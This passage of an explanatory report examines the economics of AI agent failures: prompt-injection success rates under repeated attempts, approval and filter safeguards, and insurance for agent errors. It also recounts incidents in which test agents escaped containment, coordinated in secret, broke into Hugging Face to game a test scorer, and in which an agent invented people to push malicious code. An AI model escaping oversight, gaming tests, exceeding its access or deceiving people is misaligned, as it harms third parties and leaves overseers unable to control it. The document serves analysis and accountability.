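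The share *a* also depends on *s*, because criminals attack more when attacks are more profitable. Suppose it costs a thief a fifth of a cent to put malicious text in front of one agent, and a successful attack earns him $50. At a success rate of 1 percent, he earns an average of 50 cents per agent. At 0.1 percent, he still earns 5 cents, 25 times his cost. The attack becomes unprofitable only when the success rate falls below 0.004 percent. A company could also make attacks less profitable by limiting how much each hijacked agent can spend.

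### One percent, a hundred times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1 percent per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Reducing *p* to 0.1 percent does not change the pattern. The attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63 percent.

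Real attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks are easy to attack and on others every attack fails. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, whereas success would have been almost certain if the attempts were independent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

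With safeguards, the attack success rate on the screen-based test was still 57.1 percent after 200 attempts. Filters that stop most single attacks may therefore give much less protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

### When a low rate is enough

In late 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1 percent against its browser extension. Anthropic describes the attacker in that test as a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats the 1 percent as a meaningful risk. A shop owner would be delighted to stop 99 percent of attempted thefts, and the standards differ in good part because the attackers do.

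A thief who sends the same text to thousands of shopping agents wants easy victims. If few attacks work and each can take at most $100, the company can refund the users and treat the losses like card fraud. A spy who wants one executive's mailbox can try for weeks and needs to succeed only once, so a low average success rate matters little to him.

Defenders can make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. A four-digit PIN gives a thief one chance in 10,000 with each guess, which is safe enough only because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong guesses. David C similarly recommends logging what agents do, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the early failures may be visible. But unlike a thief, who cannot practise on a copy of the victim's card, an attacker can open his own account with the same agent and practise there, where his failures look like an ordinary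 user visiting odd web pages.

If an agent has access to something valuable, it is safer to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and ask how much damage it could do. According to David C, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Similarly, a crypto exchange has to be able to afford losing everything in its internet-connected wallets.

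The same attack can also hijack many browser agents at the same time if they share a model. A company that can easily pay 1,000 unrelated refunds a year may be unable to pay a million at once.

### Safeguards borrowed from payments

Many of the safeguards for browser agents resemble those for payments:

| Payment safeguard | Counterpart for a browser agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | A classifier looks for injected text or dangerous actions | New attacks may look harmless |
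| Step-up authentication | The user confirms a purchase or email | The user may not read the request |
| Limited payment token | The agent works without the user's logins | It cannot do tasks that need an account |
| List of approved payees | The agent may use only certain sites | An approved site may contain an attacker's text |

Fortune (2025) reports that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent has none of the user's account credentials. An attacker might still make the agent give a bad answer, but could not use it to open the user's email. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task does not need an account, and otherwise suggests signing in only to the sites the task requires.

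Limiting the agent to well-known sites gives less protection than it seems to, because strangers write some of the text on those sites, such as product reviews in a large online shop. A better rule, which David C takes from a public discussion between two software developers, is to reduce the agent's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While summarising emails from strangers, an agent would then be unable to send money or read private files.

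Ordinary software enforces such a rule, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. The drawback is that people often want agents for tasks that combine outside text with private access, such as reading an invoice and paying it.

Anthropic uses two filters in its coding agent, Claude Code. One checks incoming content for injected instructions, and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions. If each missed 10 percent of attacks independently, only 1 percent would get past both. But an attack that fooled one might well be more likely than average to fool the other, so the real figure would probably be higher.

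### Do people read approval requests?

Atlas asks for confirmation before certain actions, including purchases and emails, and OpenAI tells users to check that the action and any information it would share are correct. A user who checked would have stopped the resignation letter. But confirmation protects only users who read the request, and a banking safeguard that also relied on users' attention did poorly in studies. In the 2000s, some American banks showed each customer a personal picture at login, so that a missing picture would reveal a fake site. Customers in the studies ignored its absence.

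An approval request is easier to notice than a missing picture, because the agent stops until the user answers, but it is also far more routine. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user would approve legitimate requests for an average of about 16 months before seeing a malicious one, and by then approving may have become a habit.

Asking less often could therefore make each request more useful. If the agent asked only about the riskiest tenth of those actions, and these included every attack, one request in 1,000 would be malicious. Each request should also name the specific action, as in "Send resignation letter to your chief executive?", because "Continue?" gives the user nothing to check. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should fill in the recipient and the amount, because a hijacked agent could describe its action misleadingly.

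AI companies have tried other solutions. According to Fortune, Atlas has a "Watch Mode" that helps keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites, though an agent that needs watching saves less time. Claude Code now defaults to a mode that relies on Anthropic's two filters. Filters avoid the problem of user fatigue, but an attack that gets past one copy of a filter can get past every copy, whereas a million users will not all overlook the same attack.

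Some attacks never produce a request. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker take data without the user doing anything.

A company could measure how well approval works by occasionally showing volunteers a harmless test request that does not match their task and counting how many reject it. If 40 percent did, approval would reduce the attack success rate by 40 percent for that kind of action. The company could then compare this benefit with the time users spend reviewing legitimate requests. The result would also help decide who should pay for a hijacked purchase, since a click that most people make without reading is weak evidence of consent.

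### The records a tolerable rate would need

Banks can measure card fraud mainly because customers see the charges and complain. A user whose agent has forwarded private emails to a stranger may never find out. Counting complaints would therefore work reasonably well for unwanted purchases but very poorly for stolen data.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million, but a company cannot turn this into a rate of loss without knowing how many agents were at risk. Breaches that large are also a poor guide to smaller losses, such as when a shopping agent buys the wrong printer.

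To set a tolerable rate, an AI company would need to know how many tasks its agents performed, how many encountered an attack, how many attacks succeeded and how much loss each one caused. It would have to separate tasks by the agent's access and the safeguards in use, because an average over logged-out searches and bank transfers would not reflect the risk of either. It would also need to record which incidents came from the same attack, because linked losses require larger reserves.

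To find incidents that nobody reports, the company would have to check a random sample of tasks. If reviewers found no successful attacks in 300,000 tasks, the company could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. This assumes that reviewers recognise every attack and that neither the model nor the attackers' methods change during the count.

For purchases, the company could then compare the losses with the cost of further safeguards, as a shop does with fraud. Leaked emails and deleted files would need separate limits on the number and severity of incidents, because there is no agreed price for adding them to the refund bill.

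## Insurance and guarantees for agent errors

A company that uses AI agents can pay for their mistakes itself or pay somebody else to take the risk, but it can rarely leave the cost with the supplier. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), many supply contracts provide agents "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap any other liability at the fees the customer pays. A company that pays $20,000 a year for a coding agent could therefore recover very little if the agent destroyed $2 million worth of data. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026.

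American Express has promised to cover some shopping agents' errors, and several companies now sell insurance for agents that do other kinds of work.

### Escrow, premiums and collateral in one small job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money and who pays compensation when somebody hires an agent. In the paper's main example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

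The agent's provider asks for a $2 fee. Andy puts the fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent fails, Andy gets the $2 back.

Escrow doesn't protect the $10, because the agent needs that money before it can do anything. The standard therefore adds an underwriter, which assesses the risk and agrees to bear it in exchange for a 20-cent premium from Andy. The underwriter also requires $1 of collateral from the provider, who forfeits it if the agent fails in a way the policy covers.

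If the policy covers the whole $10, the possible results are:

| Party | The exchange succeeds | The agent loses the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Gets his Canadian dollars and pays $2.20 | Gets back the $10 and the fee, and is 20 cents worse off |
| Provider | Earns $2 and gets its $1 back | Earns nothing and loses $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns 20 cents | Loses $8.80 |

The underwriter breaks even if the agent loses the money in about one of every 45 jobs, because the 20 cents it receives per job is 2.2 percent of the $9 it would have to pay for a loss. A $2.20 charge for changing $10 is unrealistic, but the example shows the steps.

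If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job ends unless Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk. An assistant acting for Andy can release the $10 only with approval from Andy or the underwriter. The standard can work alongside Google's AP2 or Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which record what the user authorised but do not specify who gets compensation if the job goes wrong.

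For jobs where only the fee is at stake, such as making a slide deck, the standard uses escrow alone. Some jobs, such as tax filing, are hard to classify. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as risking only the fee, but also note that a filing error can lead to penalties and audits. With escrow alone, the user would get the fee back but still have to pay the penalty.

The evaluator can also check a currency exchange much more easily than a tax return or a change to a company's software, because the exchange produces a bank receipt. An error in a tax return or software change might be discovered only after the provider has collected its fee.

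### A simulation with assumed failure rates

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which a user hands over money first. The median job involved about $55, and the average probability of failure was 15 percent. They chose these numbers rather than measuring them, and say the simulation does not aim to match real-world rates.

Let *M* be the money at stake and *p* the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure. The underwriter asks for collateral equal to a share *g* of the money, where

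*g* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*p* − *m*))).

Here *m* is the probability at which the provider must put up half the money, and *k* sets how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The premium is

*p* · (1 − *g*) · *M* · (1 + *λ*),

where *λ* is the margin the underwriter adds for costs, capital and profit. With *m* at 20 percent and *k* at 10, one of the combinations they tested, the terms for a $100 job would be:

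| Estimated probability of failure | Collateral | Premium with no margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26.89 | $7.31 |
| 20% | $50.00 | $10.00 |
| 40% | $88.08 | $4.77 |

The riskiest job has the lowest premium because the provider's collateral would cover most of the loss.

Each simulated user estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90 percent of the time when it was very small, but only 10 percent of the time when they had to put up the full amount. When a provider refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled the job the other half.

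With a perfectly informed underwriter and no margin, 45 percent of users chose cover, and users' average loss fell by 61 percent. Doubling the premium reduced those figures to 13 percent and 24 percent. The loss figures exclude premiums. With no margin, premiums equal the underwriter's expected payouts, so users as a group funded those payouts. Their overall gain came from the providers' collateral and from cancelled jobs that would have failed. Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent across the margins tested, but that result depends on the assumption that providers often refuse to post collateral for risky jobs.

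The underwriter that charged no margin finished $1,412 short, while with a 10 percent margin it finished $3,419 ahead. Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a margin to survive. But under their formula, an underwriter with no margin should break even on average, so the shortfall in this run was bad luck. Their conclusion is still sensible, because an insurer that only breaks even on average has nothing to cover losses from bad luck.

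Poor estimates did far more damage. In the most extreme case, the underwriter missed every risk, so it estimated the probability of failure as zero and charged nothing. 82 percent of users chose cover, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Rapid sales of agent insurance would therefore be poor evidence that insurers have priced it correctly.

Two of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, which publishes software implementing the standard, and another works for Virtuals, which has its own escrow system for agents. They have a commercial interest in the idea, but they publish the simulation's rules in enough detail for others to challenge those rules. The most important assumption for an insurer is that each job fails independently of the others.

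### A price for every action

An underwriter could also price an agent's actions one at a time. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, May 2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and its tools and has a fixed budget of risk, called a reserve. Before a risky action, the software makes a cautious estimate of the action's possible cost. If the reserve covers the estimate, the software deducts that amount and lets the agent proceed. Otherwise, it substitutes something safer, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out, or asks a person to decide.

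Chen's "Authority Frontier" curve shows what share of an agent's authority the software releases at each reserve size, generally giving riskier actions more weight. Releasing half the authority took a reserve of 289 units for a simulated refund desk and 6,457 for a database, where a deleted table might be impossible to restore.

Chen calls the test of live models "pilot-scale". Three models each did two database tasks under five combinations of controls and reserves, with five runs per setup, for 150 runs in all. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

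With a reserve of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which was nearly guaranteed because the harmful actions were priced far above 500. With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted a still-needed table in all five runs, while DeepSeek did so in two. The models also differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after a refusal, with averages from 1.0 to 2.4. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so this test is not enough to rank them. The results do suggest that an insurer should ask which model a customer uses.

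Chen also found a way around an early version of the controls. The software blocked a $500 refund but let the agent issue ten $50 coupons without charging anything to the reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up related payments before pricing them. No insurer backed the reserve and the losses were simulated, so the experiment shows that the software can block actions as designed, but not that its prices are right.

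### Policies on sale in late 2026

Businesses can already buy cover for agents' errors. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million per organisation and expanded its cover for autonomous agents. In April, Cowbell (2026) introduced Prime One, a cyber policy with limits of up to $10 million that explicitly covers AI-related incidents. It is meant for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. In November, Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for smaller firms, according to Rosanes (2026).

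The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company covers AI agent vendors and their customers, and that agents with better audit results get better terms.

A newer company, Harbor, started in October 2026 with $10 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It plans to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). This resembles Chen's proposal, but with a company that would pay for the losses. Harbor's funding is less than half of what Armilla offers to cover for one client, so Harbor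 will need low limits or larger insurers to share the losses.

### What other insurers exclude

Most older business policies do not mention AI, and insurers call the resulting exposure "silent AI". The law firm Ropes & Gray describes it as an unpriced risk for insurers, while customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

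| ISO form | What it excludes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the exclusion wording applies to any trained model that can create text, images, code or other responses, which would include the models behind most AI agents. Lyons expects disputes over which losses "arise out of" AI. Chubb, a large insurer, advises brokers to check whether an exclusion applies even when AI is only part of the cause.

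These forms would make little difference to a user whose agent bought a $900 laptop by mistake, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Exclusions in professional liability policies could matter more to businesses, because those policies cover financial losses from bad work or advice. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

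It is harder to tell how many customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but an insurer that gets permission may still leave the exclusion out of many policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

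Her description fits general liability better than cyber insurance. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. QBE, for example, still covers an ordinary cyber incident that began with AI.

Cyber policies can nevertheless leave a gap when an agent causes harm with access its owner deliberately granted. Most are written for security events, such as break-ins. If a coding agent uses valid permissions to delete its owner's database, there may be no intruder or stolen password. When an agent worked as designed but made a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as outside cyber insurance altogether.

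*One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) discusses a report in which the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM list four kinds of AI loss: payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a defective output that harms somebody else, and an outage at an important AI provider. Each could involve different policies, so a business may need to check several.

### Very little claims data

The closest thing to claims data is a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. One in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. This figure counts professionals rather than clients, so a broker with one AI loss among 500 clients counts the same as a broker whose clients all had losses. An insurer also needs to know how much each loss cost and how many agents were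 in use.

Even an individual claim can be hard to assess. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li discusses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Li writes that it was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. He sees thin records and unpredictable behaviour as the main obstacles to pricing this risk.

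Forecasts of the size of the AI agent insurance market deserve caution. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist predicts a $500 billion market, according to Fortune (2025). Munich Re estimates that the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

### Why pooling works, and when it fails

Insurance works because an insurer can predict the average loss of many customers much better than any customer can predict its own. Suppose an insurer covers *n* equal risks. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one customer's loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, and let *r* be the correlation between any two customers' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss is

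*s* · √((1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*).

The part divided by *n* shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the final *r* does not. If losses are independent, *r* is zero and an insurer with 10,000 policies faces an uncertainty of only 1 percent of *s* per policy. If *r* is 0.05, the uncertainty is about 22 percent of *s*, and even a million policies would barely reduce it. At that correlation, 10,000 policies spread the risk only about as well as 20 independent ones.

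A flaw in a widely used model could easily produce a correlation of 0.05 between firms' losses. If 10,000 firms run agents on the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a year, the expected total loss is $10 million. The insurer therefore charges each firm $1,000 before costs and profit. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms have a loss each year, and the total typically varies by about $1 million.

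Now suppose that the average is the same but that, in one year out of 50, a bad update or a new prompt injection affects many firms at once:

| Year | Firms with a loss | Total claims | Premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (49 in 50) | 68 | $6.8 million | $10 million |
| Shared failure (1 in 50) | 1,668 | $166.8 million | $10 million |

This gives a correlation of about 0.05. The insurer makes money in most years, then loses almost 16 years' worth of premiums at once when a shared failure occurs. There is an 82 percent chance that ten years pass without such a failure, so the insurer would see little warning in its records, and a manager looking at those ten years might conclude that the premium was too high.

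An insurer can reduce this uncertainty by covering firms that use different models. If the same 10,000 firms were split equally among five models that failed independently, the uncertainty would fall from 22 to about 10 percent of *s*. Failures of real models are less independent, because some prompt injections, like those in Gray Swan's benchmark, work against models from several AI companies.

The insurer could also exclude shared failures. In the example, this would cut the premium from $1,000 to $680 but leave about a third of each firm's expected loss uninsured. Some cyber insurers are already discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal. Such an exclusion could be hard to apply because a developer may blame a customer's settings for a failure that the customer blames on the model.

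Lyons gives a similar example from manufacturing. A badly adjusted AI vision system could approve an entire run of defective products before anybody noticed, producing thousands of identical claims. Losses from products sold to different customers in different places would normally be fairly independent, but these would all have the same cause.

### Can premiums and audits make agents safer?

Insurance, like refunds for fraud, can make customers less careful. A firm with a fixed $1,000 premium has no financial reason to spend $300 on a control that would halve its expected losses. If the insurer cuts the premium by $500 for firms that use the control, the firm saves $200 by buying it.

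That discount only restores the incentive the firm would have had without insurance. An insurer improves safety further if it knows better than its customers which controls work. It might learn this by comparing claims from thousands of firms, much as Falcon was trained on the records of thousands of banks. The insurer can also refuse to cover an agent with no spending limit or no record of its actions.

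Kvist argues that insurance can encourage safer development where government rules are hard to design and AI companies' voluntary promises are unreliable. AIUC is trying to encourage safer development through audits. Its AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, criticizes the certification for letting the company seeking it choose its auditor and decide which agent the audit covers. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

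AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused large claims. This sets AIUC apart from the rating agencies, but the incentive weakens as AIUC passes more of each loss on to other insurers. Even an insurer that bears all the losses may certify agents too easily if claims take years to arrive.

The lack of loss histories is a more basic problem. Suppose certification cuts a customer's annual chance of a loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. An insurer with 1,000 certified customers would expect five losses a year instead of ten. But even if certification did nothing, the insurer would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing five or fewer. Several years of data would show whether certification works if the product stayed the same, but AI companies may replace their models several times before then.

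Insurers also cannot simply reuse what they know about cybersecurity. Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. For now, insurers have to judge many agent controls by tests and engineering arguments rather than by claims data.

An insurer that cannot estimate the risk may find it easier to exclude it. Without coverage, a large firm still has good reason to prevent its agents' mistakes because it has to pay for them, but a small firm might go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Lyons expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, with exclusions from ordinary policies leading to a large market in separate ones. The policies from Armilla and Cowbell fit that pattern.

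Insurers are most likely to improve safety where errors are frequent, cause small losses and result mostly from how customers set up their agents, because insurers could then compare claims and reward the controls that work. They have less influence over a flaw in a shared model, which most of their customers cannot repair. Higher premiums for firms that use an unsafe model would put some pressure on its developer, especially if those firms could easily switch. Insurers could also charge less for models that few of their other customers use, since a failure in one of those models would cause fewer claims at once. They would still need to exclude shared failures too large for their capital, or have a government agree to pay losses above a set amount, as some governments do for nuclear accidents.

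## The July 2026 agent break-in at Hugging Face

Insurers struggle most with failures that many agents share, and in July 2026 one such failure involved hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and OpenAI did not realise the agents had attacked one until a week after the attack ended.

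### How the two companies found out

OpenAI ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages in a shared software store and reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
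| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to shut down the compromised store and fix the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
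| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats, and several signals together exposed the intruders. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected the two events only on 20 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

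METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, used the message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and later worked out how to make the company's servers release private files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the same method.

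The motive for joining that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence on both therefore comes mainly from the two companies.

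### The damage and the bill

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. When it announced the break-in, it was still checking whether the agents had reached partners' or customers' data. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services, according to a statement OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and later updated.

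Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and told law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Its investigators first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack records they needed to analyse, so they ran a freely downloadable model on the company's own computers instead. The disclosure does not include the cost of this work.

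More is known about OpenAI's costs. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that computing for the company's investigation, which covered more than 7 billion log entries, cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI's new safeguards add about 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training, and that the company's total spending is unknown.

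According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done. He did not ask for cash or sue, and the $100 million does not measure Hugging Face's loss. TechSpot reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. OpenAI did give METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, and it offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to its models for defence. Its statement mentions no payment, so each company seems to have paid for its own clean-up.

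### Why a chargeback would not help

Banks and merchants accept the card networks' rules before any theft occurs, so they know who will pay. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and no network had set rules for dividing the loss between them. Ticong, in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, asks who should pay when one company's experiment creates work and risk for another that never agreed to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also lists liability as unresolved.

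OpenAI could clearly have prevented the harm, since it chose the test, controlled the computers and could stop the agents. But like the shop that could pass on most of its fraud losses, it had too little financial reason to take precautions. Pausing the testing would have slowed its research, while part of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face.

Fraud defences that make theft unprofitable, for example by making stolen data harder to sell, would also have done little here, because the agents were seeking a better test result rather than money.

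A refund could cover the cost of rebuilding servers, and Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials much as a bank replaces a card number. But nobody can make private code secret again once an outsider has read it. OpenAI can delete its copies, but that may not be enough, because its agents also moved some of the private data through public pages on Hugging Face, where a stranger could have copied it.

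### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit relies on two state laws that do not require a contract between OpenAI and the victim. One bans unfair and unlawful business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the public.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that the models had escaped. The state also says that OpenAI misled the public about safety, withheld information from investigators, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

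OpenAI concedes in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response, which gives this argument some support. OpenAI also had reason to expect its agents to keep looking for ways around their limits, because they had been doing so since May. This weakens a defense OpenAI could offer, that it fixed the flaws it knew about in early July and the agents then found new ones.

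OpenAI said publicly that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar incidents, but OpenAI's argument is a weak defence against the claim of foreseeability, because a problem is easier to foresee when the whole industry knows about it.

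The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up its profits from the practices and return the money that people and organisations lost because of them. It also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, far less than OpenAI spent investigating the break-in. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled. Otherwise, the court-ordered changes and the loss of profits would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

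Other states have asked for information rather than money. A group of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The European inquiry

The European Commission is looking at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models gained access to three outside organisations in separate tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

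The main legal dispute is whether the EU's AI Act applies to these tests. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, but it exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, but people familiar with the inquiry say an escape during internal research can still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption looks easier to claim for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product but played only a small part in the attack.

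*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A fine that large would give developers a strong reason to contain their agents, but it would not compensate Hugging Face.

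### A similar test in Britain

In the same month, an agent run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

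AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, though the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert. An equally careful attempt on a busier or less suspicious maintainer might have worked.

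The agents could also build on one another's work. One left public messages offering to cooperate and instructions for using its accounts, which later agents found and used. On 19 July, agents in a separate test at OpenAI recovered keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal system.

Mythos 5 may have acted this way because it thought the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. An operator therefore cannot assume that an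 agent will avoid an action just because it can recognise the action as harmful.

### A warning, or a loss that past rates would miss?

On an optimistic reading, these incidents were the kind of warning that makes a system safer. The tests ran without the safeguards that commercial products have, and neither incident is known to have caused lasting harm to the public. OpenAI withdrew the research model and strengthened its monitoring, and AISI began to restrict internet access in its tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation.

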